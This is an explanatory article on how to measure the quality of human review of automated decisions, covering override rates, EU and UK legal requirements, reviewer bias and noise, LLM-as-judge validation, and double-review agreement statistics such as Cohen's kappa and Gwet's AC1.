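# Reviewer disagreement and reviewer error in the human oversight of automated decisions

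## Human review of automated decisions and what the rules ask of it

Human review of automated decisions means that a person checks what a computer system has decided about someone and can change it. Banks use it for credit applications, employers for job applications, police forces for risk scores and welfare agencies for claims. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene.

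Organisations and lawmakers rely on human reviewers to catch an automated system's errors. But reviewers also let wrong decisions stand and overturn right ones, and two reviewers may reach different answers on the same file. Anyone who runs such a process therefore needs to find out how well the reviewing works, and counting how often reviewers disagree with the system is not enough.

The worked examples use an imaginary benefits office. A system reads each application and grants or refuses it, and the office's reviewers can let that decision stand or overturn it. The office's figures are invented, and numbers from one example do not carry over to the next.

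### Where the reviewer stands

The most thorough arrangement is for a reviewer to approve each decision before it takes effect. If the system drafts a refusal, no letter goes out until a reviewer has read the file and agreed, so the office can correct an error before anyone is left unable to pay their rent. This takes a lot of labour, and pressure to finish cases quickly makes the checks less thorough. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which from 2016 to 2019 matched tax records against the incomes welfare recipients had reported, made staff formally responsible for validating its debt notices. According to the EDPS, many of them processed the notices without proper review, under targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

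Reviewing only flagged cases costs less than reviewing every case. The system decides routine applications itself and passes on those that look doubtful, for instance because the declared income conflicts with other records. If the flags are accurate, reviewers spend their time on the cases that need it. But they never see unflagged cases, so an error the system makes with confidence reaches the applicant with no chance for a human to stop it. The EDPS considers it a flawed assumption about oversight that a system will hand over its unusual cases, since it may have no mechanism for doing so.

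Reviewers can also check finished decisions, usually a sample of them, such as a few hundred files pulled some weeks after the letters have gone out. The EDPS accepts this as practical where volumes are too high for anything else, but cautions that the harm may already have happened and that applicants outside the sample get no protection. A well-drawn sample does show the whole range of output, including cases that no flag picked out. An office can combine these arrangements, and a large one probably should.

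### What an override rate can and cannot tell

Wherever the reviewer stands, the automated decision is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either upholds or overturns it.

| | Reviewer upholds | Reviewer overturns |
|---|---|---|
| **Automated decision right** | Right decision stands | False alarm |
| **Automated decision wrong** | Miss | Error caught |

An override is a reviewer's decision to overturn or change the system's decision, so both cells in the table's right-hand column count as overrides. A miss is a wrong automated decision that the reviewer lets stand. A false alarm is a correct automated decision that the reviewer flags or overturns. Prevalence is the share of all cases in which the automated decision is wrong, calculated as the bottom row's total divided by the table's total.

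The easiest figure for an office to get is its override rate, the share of automated decisions that reviewers overturn, because the office needs only a log of the reviewers' actions to compute it. But the log shows only whether a reviewer overturned a decision, and judging the quality of the review also requires knowing whether the decision was correct.

Suppose the benefits office reviews 1,000 automated decisions in a month and overturns 30 of them, a rate of 3%. The system may be good, with only 30 wrong decisions. If a careful reviewer catches 28 of these and mistakenly overturns 2 of the 970 correct ones, 4 applicants are left with a wrong decision. The same rate could also come from a bad system with 200 wrong decisions and a reviewer who skims the files. If that reviewer overturns 22 of the wrong decisions and 8 of the 800 correct ones, 186 applicants are left with a wrong decision,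 178 of them because the reviewer missed the system's error.

In symbols, let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns. Then

override rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The good system with the careful reviewer gives 0.03 × 0.933 + 0.97 × 0.002, and the bad system with the skimming reviewer gives 0.20 × 0.11 + 0.80 × 0.01. Both come to about 0.03. The overturn rate gives one equation with three unknowns, so it cannot show by itself how well the reviewer is doing. Someone who overturned 3% of decisions at random, without opening a file, would produce the same rate however many of the decisions were wrong.

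The overturn rate becomes informative once the office learns from another source what share of the decisions are wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong and the reviewers overturned 30, then they missed at least 170 errors, even if all 30 reversals were correct.

Real figures need to be read with the same caution. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves.

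Fear of consequences can also make reviewers less likely to reject an automated outcome. Staff at Poland's public employment offices could correct the profile that an algorithm gave each jobseeker, but they rarely did. Their handbook warned that the system recorded every change, and one adviser recalled a trainer telling staff that they would have to explain themselves to the ministry. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), retells the case in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft of its guidance. It recommends tracking how often reviewers reject an outcome only as a starting point for further investigation, which seems right.

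### What the law requires

In the EU, the central provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person still has a right to human intervention after the decision.

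Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it does not apply if a human really takes part. This gives organisations an incentive to include a person for show. The European data protection authorities anticipated this and wrote in their joint guidelines, which the AP quotes, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Guidelines are not law, but the EU Court of Justice took a similar position in its judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. According to a summary in a Dutch senate document, Eerste Kamer (2025), Article 22 applies if the outcome of an application depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score, even if a human takes the final decision. A benefits office whose reviewers sign whatever the score suggests may therefore be making automated decisions under the law.

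The Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber EUR 824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and for telling drivers too little about it, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (October 2026). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

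The AP has also set out when an agency may let a system choose which cases people look at. Its advice of 10 October 2024 accepted that agencies may use automated risk selection without specific legislation if, among other conditions, they investigate the risk of discrimination beforehand and reassess it periodically (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). According to a ministerial answer in the lower house about the Dutch tax, benefits and customs services (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the selection may serve only to decide whether to make enquiries or gather information, and any consequences for the person may follow only after manual handling with meaningful human intervention. This protects the people who are flagged, but it does not justify letting a system refuse unflagged applications by itself.

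Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The aim, as quoted by the AP, is "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". The article also contains a two-person rule for biometric identification. It is binding law, but its duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to systems that the Act lists by their use, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, and the later one applies to AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates.

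In the United Kingdom, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply retrospectively, as the solicitor Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. Solely automated decisions with significant effects are broadly lawful, provided that the organisation informs people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter conditions apply where the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, so they would apply to decisions about a disability benefit.

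The most detailed British guidance on what makes human involvement meaningful is still a draft, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published on 31 March 2026. The ICO expects a human to review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome. The reviewer should be able to influence the decision, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the decision. These criteria should be met for every decision about a person before the organisation applies it. Ad hoc spot-checking is not enough, because it leaves some decisions unchecked. On this reading, an office that reviews decisions only after applying them is making solely automated decisions and needs the safeguards that go with them. By the same logic, an office that reviews only flagged cases is making solely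 automated decisions in the unflagged ones.

The ICO has held for some time that a reviewer's signature does not prove involvement in a decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relays the ICO's view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Routine agreement alone does not show that review has failed, since a reviewer of a very good system should agree with it nearly always. The organisation must therefore be able to produce evidence that its reviewers assessed the outputs.

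The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* forecast final guidance that summer and, no earlier than 2027, a statutory code that courts will have to take into account. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September. Its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. The Dutch AP had already published the final version of its guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

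### Two lists of controls

An office could meet the ICO's criteria on paper without knowing how many errors its reviewers catch. It needs measurements to find out, and two regulators have published lists that include some.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. The EDPS says it did not design the checklist as a formal compliance test. A national benefits office could use it, but ticking every item would not show that the office complies with Article 22 or Article 14. The EDPS also warns that a system that frequently needs human intervention to work correctly should not be used until it is fixed, so a high override rate is not a sign of good oversight.

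For high-stakes decisions, the checklist calls for more than one person to oversee each decision independently. It defines these as decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights, and gives disciplinary proceedings and the withdrawal of funds as examples. The examples suggest a narrower category than the definition, which taken literally would require two reviewers for every application in the benefits office, since every grant or refusal has a legal effect. The institution should have a documented tie-breaker and, if necessary, a route to senior management for cases where reviewers disagree with each other or with a system that reports high confidence. It should also record how often its reviewers agree with one another. The EDPS sets no target for that rate, perhaps rightly, since reviewers who approve everything would also always agree.

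Other items test the reviewers directly. The institution should regularly inject anomalies into the work, provided this neither harms the reviewers' performance nor affects real people, and record how accurately and quickly they respond. These anomalies are seeded cases, which have a known answer and are placed among real ones. Because the office knows which row of the table each seeded case belongs in, it can count misses, which it can't do from an override log. The checklist also includes tests of how reviewers decide without the system's help, and an audit of a sample of decision logs, for example 10%, covering both positive and negative outcomes. A benefits office needs both because people the system wrongly refused may complain, while people it wrongly paid have little reason to. The 10% rate is less useful, since it would mean 20 files in a small office and 20,000 in a large one. It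 sets the auditors' workload without ensuring that the result is precise enough.

The ICO's *Human review*, a page of its audit toolkit that still refers to the old Article 22, is stricter about planning. The organisation should write down its sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and the error it will tolerate, which makes it harder to declare just any result acceptable afterwards. It should also log every override and the reasons for it. An optional measure is mystery shopping, where the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information. The AP describes this exercise more clearly. Somebody plants misleading data or a false algorithmic output, and the reviewer ought to notice and disagree. The AP adds that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly, so an office should be careful how it explains the exercise to them.

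Unusually, the toolkit also treats reviewers as a source of error. One of its controls is meant to stop them from introducing mistakes that the system would not have made, and it calls for a process to re-review or reverse decisions, for example "if there is one rogue human reviewer". That process needs a way to identify such a reviewer, and an unusual overturn rate is not enough. If one reviewer in the benefits office overturns 12% of decisions and her colleagues overturn 3%, the difference could be due to her carelessness or to her colleagues not reading the files.

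## Why a reviewer's decision is evidence and not the correct answer

To score an automated decision, an office needs a reference answer, which is the answer it treats as correct. Reviewers make errors too, although their decisions are an obvious choice for the reference answer because people made them and they are already in the file. If the office treats those decisions as correct, it will count a reviewer's error as the system's whenever the reviewer rejects a correct automated decision.

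### Judgment as measurement

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise* (2021), treat a judgment as a kind of measurement, and illustrate the idea with a stopwatch. Someone tries to produce five laps of exactly ten seconds without looking at the display. The average lap will probably be somewhat too long or too short, and that difference is the bias. The laps also scatter around their own average, and that scatter is noise. The same two parts make up the error in a judgment:

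recorded judgment = true value + bias + noise

Suppose three reviewers at the benefits office estimate how many hours of care an applicant needs each week. The true answer is 20, and they write down 20, 23 and 26. Their average is 23, so the bias is 3 hours. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, gives the book's equation for overall error, in which the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Here the squared errors are 0, 9 and 36, which average 15. The bias accounts for 9 of that, and the noise, which is the reviewers' scatter around their own average, accounts for the other 6.

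The office can calculate the 6 from several judgments of the same application, but it would need the true answer to calculate the 9. If all three reviewers had written 23, there would be no noise, but all three would be wrong.

Grants and refusals are not numbers, so the sum does not apply to them literally, but its two parts, bias and noise, still do. A reviewer who refuses too readily is biased, and one who would grant a file on Monday morning but refuse the same file on Friday afternoon is noisy. The office's log holds only one decision per file, so it contains no evidence of either.

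The system is a measuring instrument too, and its errors differ from a reviewer's. It applies the same procedure to every application, so if it misreads one employer's payslips, it will probably misread all of them. A reviewer can telephone the applicant or read a landlord's letter for which the system has no field, but may overlook a figure on the fortieth file of the day that the system picks up every time. Comparing their decisions is useful because a disagreement points to a file where something may have gone wrong, but it does not show which of them made the mistake. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), which compares several ways of scoring AI customer-service agents, makes the general point that disagreement statistics cannot identify the correct verdict.

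### What happens if the reviewer counts as the truth

Suppose a system decides 1,000 applications, each with one right answer (grant or refuse), and gets 95% of them right. A reviewer who cannot see the system's decisions gets 90% right. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the reviewer is no more likely to be wrong on the applications the system got wrong than on any others.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong | Total |
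|---|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 855 | 95 | 950 |
| **System wrong** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

When only two answers are possible, the system and the reviewer agree whenever both are wrong. They therefore agree on 855 + 5 = 860 files, and an office that treats the reviewer's decisions as correct will report that the system is 86% accurate, which is 9 points too low. By this method, a perfect system would score 90%, while a system that made exactly the same errors as the reviewer would score 100%.

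The system and the reviewer disagree on 140 of the 1,000 files, and the system is right on 95 of these, or 68%. If the reviewer's decision is always final, the office corrects 45 of the system's errors but adds 95 new ones, so its accuracy falls from 95% to 90%. On another 5 files, both are wrong and the log shows agreement, so nothing prompts anyone to reopen them.

The comparison is still useful because 45 of the system's 50 errors are among the 140 disagreements. A third person who examined only those files and always decided correctly would bring the office's accuracy to 99.5%. No real adjudicator is always correct, but one who examined only these files, 14% of the total, would see 90% of the system's errors.

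An office that knows how accurate its reviewer is can also work backwards. If *a* is the system's accuracy and *b* the reviewer's, then under independence

agreement = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

and so

*a* = (agreement − (1 − *b*)) / (2*b* − 1)

which gives (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95, the correct figure. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives a fuller version for AI models that grade other systems' outputs, with separate rates for the human's two kinds of error. The correction is impossible if the human does no better than chance (in the formula above, the denominator becomes zero). Any uncertainty about the human's error rates also carries over into the estimate for the machine.

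The formula can give the wrong accuracy if the system and the reviewer don't make their errors independently. Suppose some applications contain forged payslips that neither the system nor the reviewer spots, so that both are wrong on 30 files instead of 5. The system is still right on 950 files and the reviewer on 900, but they now agree on 910, and the formula puts the system's accuracy at 101%. The office can at least see that this figure is impossible. With 15 shared errors, however, the formula gives 97.5%, which is plausible but higher than the true accuracy of 95%.

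When a person and a model disagree, the person is sometimes the one in error. In *Enhancing Detection of Message Intents in a Mobile Health Smoking-Cessation Intervention*, trained students and a language model each labelled messages by what the sender wanted, and an expert examined the cases where they differed. In the test set, they differed on 15% of messages. The expert found that only the students were wrong in 39% of those, only the model in 55%, and both in 6%. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, an expert re-judged 85 disagreements between a human and a model about the quality of published research. The expert sided with the human in 47%, sided with the model in 31%, and chose something in between in the rest.

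These shares depend on how good the particular humans and models were, so a benefits office can't assume that its own shares would be the same. They still rule out the assumption that the human is nearly always right. Because the experts looked only at disagreements, the studies don't show how many errors the humans and the models shared.

An expert's ruling on a disagreement is another measurement that can be wrong. In *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, two annotators recorded 17 features in each of 100 clinical notes and disagreed on 165 of the 1,700 entries. A senior neurologist, who was one of the two annotators, settled these disagreements and changed their own first answer in 72 of them (44%). The other 1,535 entries went into the reference set only because the two annotators had agreed on them.

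Selecting cases because the system seems to fail on them makes the problem worse. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that image-recognition models tend to get wrong. Human or automated checks had flagged the reference label as wrong for between 42% and 48% of the apparent errors made by the five most accurate models. Similarly, in the benefits office's table, the reviewer is wrong on 10% of all files but on 68% of the disagreements. A manager who studies only the overrides will therefore see a disproportionate share of the reviewer's errors and may attribute them to the system.

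### Slips, standards and open rules

Every application in the worked example had one right answer. When two people disagree about a real case, the cause may be a slip, different standards, or a rule that allows more than one answer.

A slip occurs when a reviewer knows the rule but records the wrong decision, for example by reading a monthly income of 1,900 as 1,090. The case has a clear answer, and the reviewer would probably give it if someone pointed at the figure. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) takes the distinction between slips and mistakes from psychology. Mistakes result from wrong or incomplete knowledge. A new reviewer who leaves out overtime because they never learned that the office counts it as income makes a mistake, but it looks the same as a slip in the log.

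Reviewers can agree on the facts and still reach different decisions because they apply different standards. For example, an applicant's son has sent her money every month for five months. One reviewer counts gifts as income after three months and denies the benefit, while another counts them only after six and grants it. Each reviewer applies their own standard consistently. But if the office's guidance sets the limit at six months, the stricter reviewer is wrong in every case like this one, however carefully she reads the files.

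*Core open science practices in major medical journals* shows that data people call a gold standard can contain many reviewer errors. Two trained evaluators independently recorded which practices each article followed, and an expert settled their differences. Roughly a third of the audited labels for data sharing still needed correcting, mostly because of differing definitions of what counts as sharing and less often because of details the evaluators missed.

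In other cases the rule leaves the answer open. Suppose people who live alone get a supplement, and an applicant has separated from her husband but still shares a flat with him, with separate rooms and money. If neither the rule nor the guidance covers this, a careful reviewer could defend either answer, so if two reviewers disagree, neither has necessarily made an error. Written policies leave a good deal open. Annotators for *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* judged whether customer-service agents had handled requests correctly and whether they had followed the company's policy. Even two people reading the same policy document found it comparatively hard to agree on compliance.

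An override log records all of these cases the same way, so telling them apart requires the reviewers' reasons. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment* compared the written reasons behind conflicting ratings of clinical trials. The researchers classed a conflict as a difference of extraction if the two sides had taken different information from the trial report, and as a difference of judgment if both had found the same key points but read them differently. A benefits office could do this by adding little more than a box for reasons to its review form.

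For *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and marked which ones made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it marked their own explanation as making sense.

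By this test, 37.6% of the sentence pairs had at least one label that was an error. There was also genuine variation, with an average of 1.5 labels per pair remaining after the errors were removed. The 37.6% is not a general error rate, because the researchers deliberately chose pairs over which earlier annotators had disagreed. The test also does not always clearly separate errors from genuine variation. In one pair, one sentence said a newspaper's price "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the other said it could reach five dollars. One annotator called this a contradiction and later rejected her own explanation, but two of her colleagues accepted it.

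Even so, the sorting can be fairly consistent. In *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, a psychiatrist sorted mismatches between clinicians' and models' ratings into definite errors and cases where the transcript was ambiguous, without seeing which model had produced the rating. Independent classifications of 150 of these mismatches agreed well with the psychiatrist's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

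How the office should respond to a disagreement depends on its cause. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a workflow in which settling a disagreement leads to correcting the human rater, revising the guidelines or improving the automated judge, with no assumption beforehand about which it will be.

### What a single label discards

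If a rule allows two answers and the office records only one, some information is lost. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examined the consequences in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They use "rating indeterminacy" to mean that a rater may consider more than one rating of the same item correct. They studied language models that replace human raters in rating the outputs of other AI systems, for instance as toxic or not toxic.

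Developers usually validate such an evaluator by collecting several human ratings for each item, combining them into one label, often the majority choice, and counting how often the model matches it. Each person must pick exactly one option (a forced choice). Guerdan and colleagues propose response sets instead, where each person marks every option that could reasonably apply.

Reviewers who disagree about a case can produce the same votes as reviewers who would mostly accept either answer. Suppose two offices each ask 100 reviewers whether the separated wife lives alone. In the divided office, 60 think that only "yes" is defensible and 40 that only "no" is. In the tolerant office, 20 think that only "yes" is defensible and 80 would accept either answer, and half of those 80 happen to tick "yes". Both offices record 60 ticks for "yes" and 40 for "no", so the majority label in both is "yes".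 Yet only 40 reviewers in the divided office would accept a "no", compared with 80 in the tolerant one. The majority label leaves out the 40 dissenting ticks, and a forced choice doesn't record whether the reviewers would also have accepted the other answer.

Asking more reviewers the same question does not help, since 10,000 of them would split in the same proportions. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how people rate, nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices unless the instructions say what to do when several options apply. Adding a "maybe" option and telling reviewers to use it exactly when several options apply would be enough to recover them.

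This can lead developers to choose the wrong evaluator. Suppose people tend to tick "not toxic" when they think a comment could count as either toxic or not, while a model tends to output "toxic" for the same comments, which it also rates as borderline. The model will match the majority label poorly even though its response sets are the same as the people's. A model with poorer judgment may score higher if it happens to choose the same label as people do for borderline comments.

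In experiments with 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the evaluator selected by the usual method performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. On a toxicity task, the usual method ranked the best model second from the bottom.

The 31% gap is the largest they found and isn't typical. The existing toxicity data contained only forced choices, so that result also depends partly on the researchers' assumption about how often people who had not ticked "toxic" would still have accepted that label. Toxicity is also less strictly defined than entitlement to a benefit, for which there is usually some guidance. I expect the effect to be smaller for a rule about income limits and perhaps as large for a rule about who lives alone.

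In a simulation from an earlier version of the paper, one rating per item was enough to select equally good evaluators when the instructions covered the ambiguous cases, compared with three ratings per item when they did not. A team with a small budget may therefore sometimes do as well by writing a clearer rule as by adding two reviewers.

Indeterminacy also limits the measurement view. Hai-Jew reports that *Noise* accepts that its error equation does not apply to evaluative judgments, because the equation needs a true value. Where the rule really is open, the office can still measure how much its reviewers' decisions vary, but it cannot calculate their bias because there is no true answer to compare them with.

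### Authority to decide and accuracy

There is a good argument against dwelling on the difference between a reviewer's decision and the correct answer. Even when paying and refusing an applicant are both defensible, the office cannot settle the matter by paying half. Somebody has to give one official answer in each case, and applicants need to be able to rely on it. If every later reader of the file could reopen the decision over a difference of opinion, no decision would be final.

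The US Social Security Administration's rules for disability benefits apply this argument in *Substitution of Judgment (SOJ) in the Quality Review Process* (2025). In one example, a medical consultant finds that a claimant can occasionally lift 20 pounds, which leads to an award. A second doctor, working for the quality reviewers, reads the same evidence and puts the figure at 50 pounds, which would lead to a refusal. He cannot identify any evidence the consultant overlooked or policy she misapplied. The agency calls his objection a substitution of judgment and requires him to affirm the award. Quality reviewers must still object if a decision contradicts the evidence or breaks the agency's policy.

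This seems a sensible way to settle what the agency does, but it does not establish how much the claimant can lift. That is presumably a matter of fact, and at least one of the doctors is wrong about it. If the second doctor had received the file first and refused the claim within policy, the same rule would have let the refusal stand. The outcome therefore depends on which doctor opens the file first. This is noise in the sense of Kahneman and colleagues, and the quality review is designed not to count it as error. A low error count from such a review is evidence that staff follow the policy, but not that two doctors would reach the same decision.

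The same agency does not treat the authority to decide a case as proof that the decision is correct. Disability hearing officers have full legal power to decide their cases, but a federal regulation that FindLaw (2025) reproduces allows a senior official to take a sample of their decisions and review whether they are correct before the agency issues them.

The ICO expects every reviewer to have the authority to alter the system's decision, but this authority does not make reviewers' decisions more accurate either. The reviewer in the worked example still gets 100 files in 1,000 wrong when his decision is final. Similarly, an appeal tribunal's ruling binds the office, but that does not establish how well the ruling serves as a reference answer.

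An office therefore has to record the official decision separately from the evidence about it. For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the researchers kept every annotator's original label after adjudication and stored each adjudicated label with a written justification. Many case-management systems probably overwrite the reviewer's entry with the final ruling. The file then shows no sign of a dispute, so nobody can use it to estimate how often the reviewers were wrong.

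## Measuring agreement between reviewers

An office can measure how often its reviewers disagree by running a double-review study, in which two or more reviewers independently decide the same cases. The study is separate from the daily work, and its value depends mostly on choices the office makes before the reviews begin.

### Running a double-review study

The office starts by writing down the question and the permitted answers. "Is this decision all right?" is too vague, because one reviewer might object to a badly worded letter that another would ignore. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) asked reviewers with PhD-level statistical training only whether a data analysis contained a methodological error so serious that nobody should trust its estimate. The instructions told them not to fail an analysis just because they preferred a different method. The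 office also has to decide what reviewers should do when they cannot tell. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had clinicians check the decisions of clinical AI systems. On some questions they could answer "cannot determine", and the study never counted that answer as a finding that the decision was safe.

The office then draws a random sample from all decisions, including those that nobody flagged, and adds extra cases of any rare kind it cares about. Suppose it issues 10,000 decisions a month, and 400 of them concern couples who have separated but still share a home. A random sample of 300 would include only about 12 of these, so the office draws 100 of the 400 and 200 of the other 9,600.

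The extra cases distort the overall figure unless the office corrects for them. If two reviewers agree on 70 of the 100 separated couples' files and on 190 of the other 200, they agree on 87% of the sample. But separated couples make up a third of the sample but only 4% of the work. Weighting each group by its share of the work gives 0.04 × 70% + 0.96 × 95%, or about 94%. The coefficients described below need the same weights. Chen and colleagues drew extra cases that an AI judge had marked as bad, then weighted their agreement statistics to represent all the judged decisions.

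The office then assigns the cases so that every possible pair of reviewers shares some of them. Six reviewers form 15 pairs, so 300 cases give each pair 20 and each reviewer 100. Fixed pairs would be easier to organise, but if two strict reviewers always work together and two lenient ones do the same, both pairs may agree very well even though applicants' results depend on which pair gets the file. Twenty cases are too few to judge a particular pair, but together the shared cases let the office compare all six reviewers. The office should allocate files at random within each group of cases, so that the harder ones don't go mostly to the same reviewers.

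While deciding, a reviewer must not see the other reviewer's decision or notes. The file should also look as it did on the day of the original decision, since a later appeal letter could reveal the answer. In the clinical study, the annotators knew the patient's final diagnosis but otherwise saw only the evidence available at the time of each decision.

The office can also hide the system's output, depending on what it wants to know. Reviewers then grant or refuse each application themselves, which measures their own judgment, and the office checks afterwards whether their decisions match the system's. Showing reviewers the output is closer to how they normally work, but two reviewers may then agree partly because both followed the system. An office with the resources could handle half the cases each way, and every office should report whether reviewers saw the output.

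Reviewers should receive some of their cases a second time without being told, perhaps a month later and with names and file numbers changed. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* used repeated readings of the same scans in this way, comparing first and second readings as well as comparing readers with each other. Self-agreement is a useful benchmark because, if nobody remembers the repeated files, two reviewers cannot, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves.

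Each reviewer submits an answer before discussing the case and cannot change it afterwards. If the reviewers talk first, the agreement the office measures reflects how well they persuade each other. Chen and colleagues locked every answer on submission.

### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two reviewers have each decided the same 1,000 cases in the benefits office, with the following result.

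| Table A | Reviewer 2 upholds | Reviewer 2 overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1 upholds** | 900 | 40 | 940 |
| **Reviewer 1 overturns** | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| **Total** | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of cases on which both reviewers gave the same answer, here (900 + 20) / 1,000, or 92%. It is easy to understand, and every report of a double-review study should include it. But two reviewers who uphold nearly every decision will agree on most cases even if they never agree about which decisions are wrong.

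Chance-corrected coefficients compare raw agreement with the agreement that some model of chance would produce. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 have the same form:

coefficient = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *a* is raw agreement and *c* is the chance term. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means raw agreement equals the chance term. The two coefficients differ only in their formula for *c*.

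For kappa, Cohen assumed that the reviewers decide independently while each keeps their own overturn rate. In Table A each reviewer upholds 94% of cases and overturns 6%, so

*c* = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887

and kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or 0.29.

For AC1, Gwet assumed that reviewers know the answer in some cases and toss a fair coin in the others, as Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. Whenever someone tosses a coin, the two agree half the time. Nobody can observe how often this happens, so Gwet estimated it from how evenly the answers split. If *π* is the average of the two overturn rates, the estimated share of cases with at least one coin toss is 4*π*(1 − *π*), and half of that is the chance term:

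*c* = 2*π*(1 − *π*) = 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113

AC1 is therefore (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or 0.91.

Agreement on a category needs no model of chance. For overturning, it is twice the number of cases that both reviewers overturned, divided by the sum of their overturns:

2 × 20 / (60 + 60) = 33%

If someone picks one of these 120 overturns at random, there is a 33% chance that the other reviewer also overturned the decision. For upholds, the chance of a match is 96% (1,800 of 1,880).

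### The same raw agreement, a different kappa

Now suppose that two reviewers decide another 1,000 cases, and that overturning is as common as upholding.

| Table B | Reviewer 2 upholds | Reviewer 2 overturns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1 upholds** | 460 | 40 | 500 |
| **Reviewer 1 overturns** | 40 | 460 | 500 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is again 92%. Both chance terms are now 0.50, so kappa and AC1 are both (0.92 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.84.

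| | Table A | Table B |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw agreement** | 92% | 92% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| **Gwet's AC1** | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| **Agreement on overturning** | 33% | 92% |
| **Agreement on upholding** | 96% | 92% |

Kappa and AC1 differ because their chance terms move in opposite directions as one answer becomes much more common than the other. Two reviewers who uphold nearly every decision will nearly always agree, even if they judge independently, so kappa's chance term rises towards 1 and leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. In Table A, the reviewers' agreement exceeded kappa's chance term by 3.3 percentage points out of a possible 11.3. AC1's chance term falls towards 0 in the same situation because, in Gwet's model, lopsided answers indicate that reviewers rarely guess.

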